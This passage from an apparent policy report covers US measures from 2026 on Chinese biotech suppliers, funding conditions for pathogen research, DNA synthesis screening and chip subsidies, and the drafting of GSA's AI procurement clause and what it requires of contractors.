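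The estimate may be too optimistic if many companies try to switch at once. Qualified factories are in limited supply, and Greenberg Traurig expects many customers to look for space when the list is published. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also approve a change of factory for a drug already on the market. Changing factories while the FDA is still reviewing a drug can lengthen the review.

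WuXi's expert witness described switching manufacturers as close to developing the manufacturing process again. The new factory has to show that its process works, take over the testing methods and send more paperwork to the FDA. All this work also makes customers unlikely to return. According to the expert, WuXi has effectively lost a customer once the customer starts to qualify a replacement, even if the old contract has years to run. This supports the view in *WuXi AppTec’s scarlet letter and the escalating US-China geopolitical conflict*, an article in the trade publication Pharma Manufacturing, that the ruling came too late to undo the damage.

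The two accounts differ partly because they describe different stages of drug development. A company with an early drug candidate may only have to move some experiments, while one with a drug in late trials or on the market would have to repeat much more work. Customers are therefore likely to take new projects elsewhere first. WuXi's revenue would then be slow to reflect the Act's effect, because income from old projects can hold steady for years.

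### What supporters and critics want

The Act's supporters in Congress want Americans to depend less on China for medicines. In *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, complained that American companies were helping China's biotechnology industry while American laboratories stood empty. On the day the Act became law, the chairs of several congressional committees asked the Pentagon to list WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics and a related company, WuXi XDC.

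This argument fits the Act poorly because the government must show that a supplier has links to the Chinese state or military before listing it. A private Chinese company with no such links could make a large share of America's drugs and stay off the list. The Act is better suited to the narrower worry that a company will share genetic data or technology with the Chinese government.

American biotechnology companies have conflicting interests. A manufacturer that competes with WuXi gains when WuXi loses customers, while a small drug developer that has to switch manufacturers may pay more and wait longer for its first batch. Some companies openly support tougher rules, and in November 2026 the House committee reported private-sector support for its latest proposals in *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee’s Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026). But Garguilo (2026), chief editor of the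 trade publication Outsourced Pharma, welcomed the WuXi ruling as "a little sanity", while accepting that the United States has legitimate questions about how to protect its drug supply.

China's government sees the measures as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Its state newspapers make the same argument, for example in China Daily's *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026). The WuXi ruling strengthened this argument somewhat, because the Pentagon had published a serious accusation that its evidence did not support. But the ruling also showed that a Chinese company can challenge the US government in an American court and win.

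### Several measures against BGI

BGI, based in Shenzhen, is one of the world's largest gene-sequencing businesses and controls MGI, which makes sequencing machines. The US government has taken several measures against BGI, each restricting different people.

| Measure | Who must comply | What it restricts | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H list | The Pentagon and, from June 2027, its contractors' supply chains | Pentagon contracts | June 2026 |
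| BIOSECURE Act | Agencies, contractors and grantees | Federally funded use | About August 2028, if OMB lists BGI |
| Forced-labour import list | All importers | Goods made by BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI | 29 October 2026 |

The third measure is the only one that reaches buyers with no federal money. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security added the three companies to a list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. Customs officers now presume the companies' goods involve forced labour and turn them away unless the importer proves otherwise. The department said the companies had helped the government of Xinjiang, a region in western China, monitor ethnic minorities with genetic data, according to a copy of its announcement in Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026).

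It also accused them of using materials from Xinjiang or working with the regional government to obtain forced labour, according to Tang's (2026) Associated Press report, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*. BGI denied using forced labour. China's commerce ministry called the decision "political manipulation" and promised to protect its interests.

The import ban is likely to matter more to private laboratories than the BIOSECURE Act does. A laboratory with no federal money could ignore the Act and keep buying from MGI, but it now needs an importer who can prove that the goods are free of forced labour. The ban covers goods, so it does not by itself stop an American company from paying BGI to sequence samples in China.

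The effect on BGI and MGI may still be limited. MGI said that the United States was a small part of its business and that it would try to get off the list, according to Ma (2026), in *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting*. MGI has an interest in reassuring investors, but if its claim is right, American measures can remove its machines from American laboratories without much slowing its growth elsewhere. The Commerce Department's export controls restrict what companies can sell to BGI, rather than what they can buy from it.

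### Proposed limits on investment

Separately from procurement, the Treasury wants to restrict American investment in Chinese biotechnology. In October 2026 it proposed adding biotechnology to the rules under the COINS Act, a 2025 law on American investment in sensitive Chinese industries such as semiconductors and AI. Some deals would face new screening requirements, and the Treasury would prohibit others (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*). The proposal would apply to private investment even if the company involved had never worked for the government. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue final COINS Act rules.

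*Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) notes that the proposal exempts licensing deals, in which a drug company pays for the rights to a Chinese company's drug. It would affect deals in which investors buy shares. One popular kind is the "NewCo", a new company that uses outside investors' money to acquire the rights to a Chinese drug, often giving the Chinese developer a stake in return. Barrie (2026), in *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*, expects the rule to affect these too. Large drug companies could keep buying the rights to Chinese drugs, while venture capital firms that back new companies around them would face more restrictions.

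The Biotech Investment National Security Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin introduced in August, would also bring licensing deals and joint ventures under review. If it passed, a drug company could need federal clearance to license a Chinese drug, even if it planned to develop the drug entirely with its own money. None of these investment measures would stop the company from hiring a Chinese CDMO to make the drug.

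## What can conditions on grants and subsidies control?

The BIOSECURE Act requires grantees to avoid certain companies, but funding conditions can cover much more of what a recipient does. US agencies use them to control which experiments a university runs, where it buys synthetic DNA and how much a subsidised chipmaker can expand in China. A December 2025 executive order is even meant to influence state AI laws through conditions on broadband grants.

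### How a funding condition works

A university agrees to the conditions on a grant when it accepts the money, and it is usually responsible if one of its researchers breaks them. Depending on the rule, it may have to certify that the work complies, have a committee review risky experiments, or report problems to the agency. If the university breaks the terms, the agency can suspend or end the grant and may refuse to fund it in future.

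Biologists have worked under such rules since 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). Congress debated turning the guidelines into law but never did, so they still apply as a condition of funding. NIH (2026) compares the current requirements with a proposed replacement. Under the current ones, an institution must register a biosafety committee and report changes to it every year. It must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures immediately.

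A funding recipient that falsely certifies compliance can be liable for fraud under the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its losses, and a whistleblower who sues on its behalf can keep part of the money. To win, the government must show that the falsehood was "material", meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. Two policies from 2026, on dangerous pathogens and on DNA orders, therefore tie compliance to payment decisions in advance. This helps the government's case but does not guarantee a win, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not settle whether a falsehood about it is material.

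Both policies also allow agencies to cut off an offender's life sciences funding for up to five years. For a university that receives $200 million a year in such funding, a five-year ban would cost $1 billion, so even a 1 per cent chance of a ban has an expected cost of $10 million. Few experiments are worth that much to a university. But an agency may hesitate to stop hundreds of unrelated projects over one researcher's mistake, and universities may count on that.

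NIH has shown that it can cancel grants on a large scale. Between March and June 2025, it ended more than 2,500 grants and cut at least $3.2 billion in funding, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. It made the cuts mostly because the administration's priorities had changed, not because grantees had broken safety rules. Judges have ordered it to reverse some of them.

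### Research on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or other agent in ways that can make it more harmful or transmissible, often to help scientists predict how it might evolve. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to review proposals case by case.

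A separate policy made universities responsible for spotting research that someone could misuse. The government released it in September 2014 and gave institutions a year to prepare, according to the Federal Register's *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014). The policy covered 15 named agents and toxins. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May. The order required officials to replace the 2024 policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

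The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), no longer relies on a list of agents. It bars research that both has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and could seriously harm society. Agencies also may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern.

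Before applying for money, a researcher must state in writing whether the proposal meets or might meet this definition, and an official at the institution must certify the application. If the proposal might meet the definition, a committee of at least five experts at the institution weighs the risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the work sends it to an independent review body, which has a target of 90 days to make a recommendation. A researcher whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop work at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

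The system relies heavily on researchers' own answers. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that a project raises no concern, so a false statement would have at most a one in four chance of being audited in a year, unless the funding agency had already noticed the problem.

The funding ban is in force, but the government was still setting up the reviews in late 2026. The policy called for the review body by 18 October and agency guidance by 17 November, and gives institutions until 16 January 2027 to form their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says projects NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until NIH's own requirements are in place.

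Microbiologists worry that the definition is too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and that its strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer laboratories instead. A definition based on outcomes can cover a dangerous agent that nobody thought to list. But it also leaves researchers to guess what a reviewer will consider serious harm, and with five years of funding at stake, some will probably avoid useful work that might fall under the definition.

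The policy mostly leaves out research done only on computers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that scientists may use federal money to build AI models that design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent.

No public figures show how often institutions comply with these rules. The best-known enforcement case involves EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed part of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, found that EcoHealth had filed a progress report nearly two years late and had not promptly reported an experiment that may have exceeded the grant's limits. EcoHealth disputed the findings.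 In January 2025, more than five years after the report was due, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. An agency that relies on grantees to report problems can be slow to act when they do not, especially if the laboratory is abroad.

### DNA screening: a rule for buyers, aimed at sellers

DNA companies that screen orders check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). HHS issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010.

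In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tried to make screening necessary in practice for suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA without regulating them. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) told agencies to require their grantees to buy these products only from providers that screened. OSTP expected other research funders to adopt the same rule. It revised the framework that September, and the requirements took effect on 26 April 2025. To keep selling to federally funded laboratories, suppliers had to take the six steps listed in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

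Some suppliers responded with public statements of compliance. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* states that the company follows the framework. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* makes the same commitment and mentions the duty on federally funded buyers. These statements are good evidence that a rule for buyers can influence sellers, but they are self-reported. Tests have found that screening does not always work as intended, so a signed statement is weak evidence of how well a supplier screens.

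The framework's duties had been in effect for nine days when Executive Order 14292 required OSTP to revise or replace it within 90 days. OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, wrote to OSTP that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed (Ossoff, 2026). A supplier that had paid for better screening in 2025 could not tell whether its customers would still need it.

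The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security group, describes how it works. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the services that check sequences. A supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, to a service that has passed. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Grantees and their subrecipients may buy only from suppliers that meet these requirements, which HHS and the Department of Agriculture will list publicly.

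The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a laboratory. New ones may run only jobs that an approved service has authorised, except for limited offline use.

None of this binds buyers yet. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027, and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a training provider's guide from the end of November, advises institutions to prepare before the purchasing deadlines. Those deadlines may slip because NIST's duties depend on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for so much work in so little time. In the same article, Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but criticised its vague wording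 and its minimum length for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it does not require anyone to replace the many older machines already in use.

### How many suppliers screen?

The industry has long estimated that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, companies that have agreed to screen orders and customers, have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This is the usual figure for coverage, but because it measures capacity, it gives little indication of how many small companies are outside the group. It also leaves out DNA that laboratories make on their own machines.

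Counting companies would probably give a lower figure. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). This suggests that it thinks the present share is smaller. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count.

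Under the earlier model, a supplier with many federally funded customers will probably screen all orders, because screening private orders too may cost less than keeping two sets of procedures. A supplier with only private customers loses nothing by not screening, and can charge less than suppliers that do. Foreign suppliers face the same choice if they want to sell to American universities. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

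Many of the companies that already screen want Congress to remove the advantage of competitors that don't. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), dated 3 June, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), members of the consortium. They warned that a lack of knowledge has kept most people from making biological weapons, and that AI could weaken that barrier.

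Bipartisan bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would put screening duties into law. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one bill that covers every supplier, reseller and machine maker, whoever the customer is, and requires the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its current term ends in early January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

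A statute would also be harder to undo. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that changes between administrations could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening. The long wait for a replacement framework supports that view.

### Chip subsidies and expansion in China

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for American chip factories, on the condition that recipients not materially expand chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years after an award. The Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023 set the thresholds for material expansion.

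| Recipient's factory in China | Limit |
|---|---|
| Existing, advanced chips | Up to 5% more capacity from added space or production lines |
| New, advanced chips | Not allowed |
| Existing, older chips | Up to 10% more capacity from added space or production lines |
| New, older chips | At least 85% of output must go into products used in China |

For processors, "older" means the 28-nanometre generation or earlier. An advanced factory that makes 100,000 wafers a month could add a line for up to 5,000 more. Gains from better machines in the same space do not count towards the limits, so a company can still modernise its Chinese factory if export controls let it buy the equipment.

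A company that breaks the limit may have to repay the whole award. It can also lose the money if it enters certain joint research or technology licensing deals with Chinese companies of concern. Congress attached a similar ten-year rule to a tax credit for chip factories, which extends the limit to companies that never won a grant.

A university that breaks the terms of a research grant mainly risks losing future grants, whereas a chipmaker may have to repay money it has already spent on a factory. TSMC, for example, has a factory in Nanjing and won up to $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. Once it has received the full amount, a forbidden expansion in China would have to be worth more than $6.6 billion to justify the repayment.

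The department does not appear to have recovered any award because a recipient expanded in China. Recipients may have obeyed the condition, but many had little chance to break it, because US export controls have restricted equipment for advanced Chinese factories since October 2022. The condition probably matters more for older chips, which those controls affect less. It does not slow Chinese companies such as SMIC, which receive no American subsidies.

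An agency can also give up some of its conditions in a later deal. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in return for money that included the company's unpaid CHIPS grants. Intel said the deal removed the repayment and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had already received. The revised agreement also dropped the project milestones, though it kept restrictions on expanding in certain countries.

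### Broadband money and state AI laws

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 targets state AI laws with a funding condition. In 2021 Congress created a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband, and most of the money goes through the states. The administration later told states to choose cheaper projects, which was expected to leave about $21 billion unspent. The order directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, to deny states with such laws their share of the leftover money. It set a deadline of 11 March 2026 for the list of laws and the funding terms.

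Other agencies must consider similar terms for their own grants. For example, a state might have to promise not to enforce an AI law while it receives the money.

Supporters of the order say that different rules in every state would burden AI developers, particularly small ones. The order tells the department to explain how those rules could undermine the broadband programme. The link between state AI rules and broadband funding is much weaker than the one between a biology grant and laboratory safety, which gives states a possible basis for challenging the condition in court. Congress had rejected a version of the idea in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have used broadband money to discourage state AI regulation.

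The sums may be too small to influence the largest states. An equal split of $21 billion among the 56 eligible states and territories would give each a one-time $375 million. California, which has some of the most important AI laws, has an annual budget of more than $300 billion. A smaller state with a large rural population has more reason to accept the conditions.

If a state repealed a law, it would no longer bind any AI developer, including those that take no federal money. This condition could therefore have the broadest effect of any of the conditions, but its effect is also the hardest to assess. Legislators also weaken AI bills because companies lobby them or because they change their minds, so a repeal would not by itself show that federal money had caused it.

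### Does privately funded work escape?

Most funding conditions leave out people who pay for their own work, but some reach further than the project the government funds.

| Condition | Effect on work paid for with other money |
|---|---|
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | Apply to all such research at an institution with NIH support for it |
| July 2026 pathogen policy | Institutions with federal life sciences money must report risky private projects each year, but the funding ban does not stop them |
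| November 2026 DNA policy | No duty on private buyers |
| CHIPS Act limits | Apply to the recipient's own spending in China |

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a new policy that would extend the approach of the agency's guidelines to all laboratory research with biological hazards to human health, "irrespective of the source of funding", at any institution that receives NIH money. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. Outsiders now have to request accident reports from the government. Under the new policy, institutions would have to post them on a public website, which would provide some of the missing evidence on compliance.

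Even without such a rule, a university has practical reasons to apply one standard to all its research. Its federally and privately funded researchers often share rooms, freezers and staff, and running two safety systems in one building makes mistakes more likely. Under both 2026 policies, one researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

Private companies have less reason to follow grant conditions, but some do. Many voluntarily adopted NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory there, regardless of who funded the work. The July 2026 policy adds some pressure by stating that if institutions without federal funding ignore its standards, this may affect their chances of getting funding later. That might persuade a start-up that hopes for a federal grant to comply. Nobody appears to have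 measured how many private laboratories follow either set of rules.

How much the gap matters depends on the danger. A rule that covers most laboratories prevents a roughly proportional share of the accident risk, assuming the others are no more careless. But someone who wants dangerous DNA for deliberate misuse can look for a supplier that does not screen, so raising coverage from 80 to 90 per cent reduces the risk of misuse less than proportionally.

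The government accepts that grants cannot close this gap. A footnote to the July policy says that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at all American organisations will require further legislation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only federal biosafety and biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of pathogens and toxins.

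## How are rules for AI written into government contracts?

When an agency buys an AI system, it can write rules for that system into the contract. Since October 2026, a standard GSA clause has given agencies that buy through GSA the right to test language models and to stop using them at any time. The clause also requires sellers to report when they weaken a model's safeguards. But much of the clause protects government data, and GSA dropped its most ambitious attempts to control the models themselves after companies and civil liberties groups objected.

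### Ways to buy AI

Agencies often buy AI as a commercial product through GSA's pre-negotiated Multiple Award Schedule contracts. In commercial purchases, an agency generally needs a statute or an approved waiver to add a term that is unusual in the market, as the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) explains in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*. Commercial terms tend to favour the seller. For example, a typical agreement lets an AI provider keep information about how customers use the system and use it to improve the product it sells to others.

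An agency can also negotiate a contract for a system built to its own specification, or use an "other transaction" agreement.

| Route | Where the terms come from | What the agency can demand | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase under the FAR | What other customers get | Little that is unusual, without a statute or waiver | The contractor usually keeps working and claims money later |
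| Custom contract under the FAR | Standard clauses and the agency's specification | Much more, usually at a higher price | The same |
| Other transaction agreement | Negotiation, largely from scratch | Whatever the seller will accept | Whatever process the agreement sets out |

The Open Contracting Partnership (2025), a non-profit that works on public purchasing, reports that public bodies are mostly choosing off-the-shelf licences over custom systems, and that more central agencies are negotiating for a whole government. An agency that buys off the shelf has less say over the terms, but a central buyer like GSA can regain some influence because a seller that rejects its terms loses many customers.

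### From White House policy to a contract clause

In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on how agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Both favour American products. That July President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

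In a third memorandum, M-26-04, OMB explained how to apply the principles. It called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", according to the law firm Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. As with the 2026 policies on pathogens and DNA orders, that wording could help the government sue for fraud if a contractor falsely claimed to comply.

These documents instruct agencies, so a company has to follow them only if an agency puts matching terms in the company's contract. GSA set out to write those terms as a single clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in its own supplement to the FAR.

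The first draft, published in March 2026, went much further than the executive order. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the terms the Pentagon was demanding at the time. The system could not have refused a request on the basis of its developer's policies, although the developer would not have had to retrain it. The draft would also have banned foreign AI and given the government ownership of any custom work. Companies on GSA's schedule would have had to accept the clause within 60 days or been removed from it.

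Tillipman thought the ban on refusals could make AI systems less reliable. Some refusals come from a model's training and others from filters and instructions around it, and the two are hard to separate. Developers often add these limits because they do not trust the model's answers on subjects such as medicine or law. Removing them could make it harder to meet the draft's separate requirement for truthful answers. The draft also did not specify who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a confidently stated error. In its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about the changes, including the broad licence.

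GSA published a second draft of its AI contract clause on 17 June. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft dropped the "any lawful" licence, and it protected technology that a contractor had developed before the contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed these changes and a new, risk-based approach to foreign ownership. It still wanted more time to comply, and warned that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could not meet the clause's flow-down terms.

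GSA received more than 75 comments on this draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia pointed out that the publisher of an open model might never deal with the government or see its data. Palantir, which builds other companies' models into its software, objected to being held responsible for how those models behave and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. Four civil liberties and technology policy groups objected to the "unbiased AI principles".

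The table shows what changed between the drafts and the final clause.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All AI that a contractor supplies or uses for the contract | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Language-model products that the government buys |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Risk-based screening of foreign ownership | Foreign-control rules, with exceptions for fully open models |
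| Political content | No "ideological dogmas" | No embedded "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" to give accurate and objective answers |
| Other companies' models | Contractor responsible for every provider's compliance | "Due diligence" over developers, operators and others | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension of use | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |

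Most of the changes help sellers, but the government gained a broader right to suspend use. GSA says it took comments into account, and one new definition closely follows a test that Tillipman proposed at a public session in July. The companies' threat to sell elsewhere was also credible, because leading AI developers earn only a small share of their revenue through GSA's contracts.

### What the final clause requires

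GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before it completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it took effect on 19 October, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Officers can also add it to existing contracts. It stays in force until GSA rescinds it or replaces it with a formal rule.

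The GSA's AI clause applies when the government buys a product, such as a chatbot or an AI agent, in which a language model is a material feature and the model receives or produces government data. It normally doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only within its own business. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

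Government data can include records of how officials use an AI system, as well as the documents they upload and the answers they receive. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026), Tillipman explains that a provider can promise not to train on a customer's data and still learn a lot from how the customer uses the system. A sudden rise in activity at one agency, or a task that officials keep abandoning, may reveal what the agency is working on or what it will want to buy next. GSA's June draft of the clause tried to protect this "government usage context" without defining it. The final clause defines it as records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or allow someone to infer a material fact about its nonpublic activities, even if they do so only when combined.

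A contractor must pass the clause on to any subcontractor that handles government data and designs, develops, deploys or operates the model. Suppose a small company sells agencies a document-analysis tool built on Claude, and the tool sends officials' documents to Anthropic. The company must pass the terms on to Anthropic and make its "best efforts" to check that Anthropic can meet them. Tillipman called this a "David and Goliath problem" in the clause's first draft, because a small seller has little power over a large developer. The final wording reduces the small company's legal risk but doesn't increase its bargaining power.

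The clause gives a contractor 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a material violation of its terms. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model perform worse or less truthfully.

The seven-day notice is the closest the clause comes to a rule on AI safety. It does not stop a developer from weakening its safeguards, and it can arrive after the change. The agency can then run its own automated tests and suspend use if it finds the results unsatisfactory. If the agency ends the contract because of the contractor's failure, it can recover the cost of removing the system, up to 25 per cent of the affected order.

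These rights are useful only if agencies have staff who can run the tests and understand the results. Tillipman says most agencies lack the technical and contractual skills to enforce even simpler terms. In *Governance as a “Blocker”*, she warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are also shrinking the government's purchasing workforce. Contractors show compliance with the clause largely through their own records and subcontractors' statements, so, as with Section 889, the government may not find out about a violation that nobody reports.

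The treatment of open models depends on how much the developer publishes. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms on to the developer of a "fully open" model, which comes with its code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). This exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights. Many of the best-known downloadable models, including DeepSeek's, are in that group. The practical effect is unclear, because a developer that never handles government data may not count as a subcontractor anyway.

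GSA also removed most of the "unbiased AI" language. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model admit uncertainty and prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and ask for documents about the unbiased AI principles, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could call content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with its developer. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also sees room for political pressure, but less than in the earlier drafts.

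The clause covers AI that agencies buy. No federal acquisition rule yet covers how agencies use AI to judge bids, and industry groups and lawyers want the FAR Council to write standards, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

### Can contracts take the place of laws?

Tillipman supports testing rights and limits on the use of government data, but she objects to using contracts to settle questions she thinks Congress and the courts should decide. Contracts bind only those who sign them, and they often give a company no quick way to enforce a limit on the government.

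Tillipman uses OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon as an example. After a public backlash, the company announced new wording under which the military would not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The Pentagon is the first to decide what those laws allow. The word "intentionally" may also exclude information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of other work. If OpenAI objected, resolving the dispute could take months or years, and by then the military would already have used the system. Tillipman thinks OpenAI's technical controls may protect people better than the contract does, since they can block a use before it happens. But the Pentagon has said it wants models without such constraints.

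Supporters of governing through contracts reply that legislatures often fail to act. The science policy group FAS argues that AI laws are hard to pass, especially in the states, and that some of the most important decisions about public-sector AI are already made in contracts. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that purchasing may be one of government's most effective tools for regulating AI.

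The GSA clause partly supports this reply. GSA took about seven months to go from a first draft to a working rule, held two rounds of public comment and made large changes in response. Tillipman's complaint about a lack of public debate therefore applies more to the Pentagon's private agreements than to the clause. Her point about durability still applies, because a later administration could rescind the clause without a vote in Congress. The clause also leaves out much of the market, because the Pentagon accounts for nearly all of the potential value of federal AI contracts and can buy AI through its own agreements.

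### What city and state buyers do

Contract terms can only help if somebody negotiates the contract. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) found in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* that officials in American cities often start using AI without negotiating one. They interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and compared the answers with the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates. Five of the seven cities could not build their own AI. The researchers recruited the cities through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented, so the study is better evidence of how purchasing can go wrong than of how often it does.

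In a full competitive purchase, a city sets requirements, scores the bids and negotiates a contract. But below a certain price, many cities let employees buy what they like with a government payment card. Many AI tools are free or cheap enough to fall under that limit, and the city then accepts the seller's standard terms. One city's trial of generative AI cost $5. An IT director in another city said his department often could not see small purchases until afterward. Cities also join contracts that another government has negotiated, often without adding their own terms.

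Free AI tools can be risky, but the price limits are based on the idea that expensive purchases are the risky ones. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that might have exposed residents' information to the company that provided it.

Cities that did negotiate often did not know what to ask for, and sellers tended not to volunteer basic facts about their systems. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the seller that it might give wrong answers. Another city had trouble reaching a supplier, then discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Some employees regretted the contracts once problems appeared in use, but cities often did not renegotiate.

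Three of the seven cities had already changed how they bought AI. Some borrowed questions and contract terms from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that began in San José, California. The coalition's model agreement requires a seller to plan for AI incidents, fix them and let the government audit the system. Most cities chose only the parts they considered most important. Three cities had also set up an AI review separate from the purchasing process, which could also cover free tools.

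State purchases are often larger than city purchases. For *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) spent more than two years gathering state AI contracts through records requests and public databases. FAS later analysed more than 600 of them and found a median value of about $1 million. A contract of that size would normally go through a formal purchasing process, so states have more opportunity than cities to set terms.

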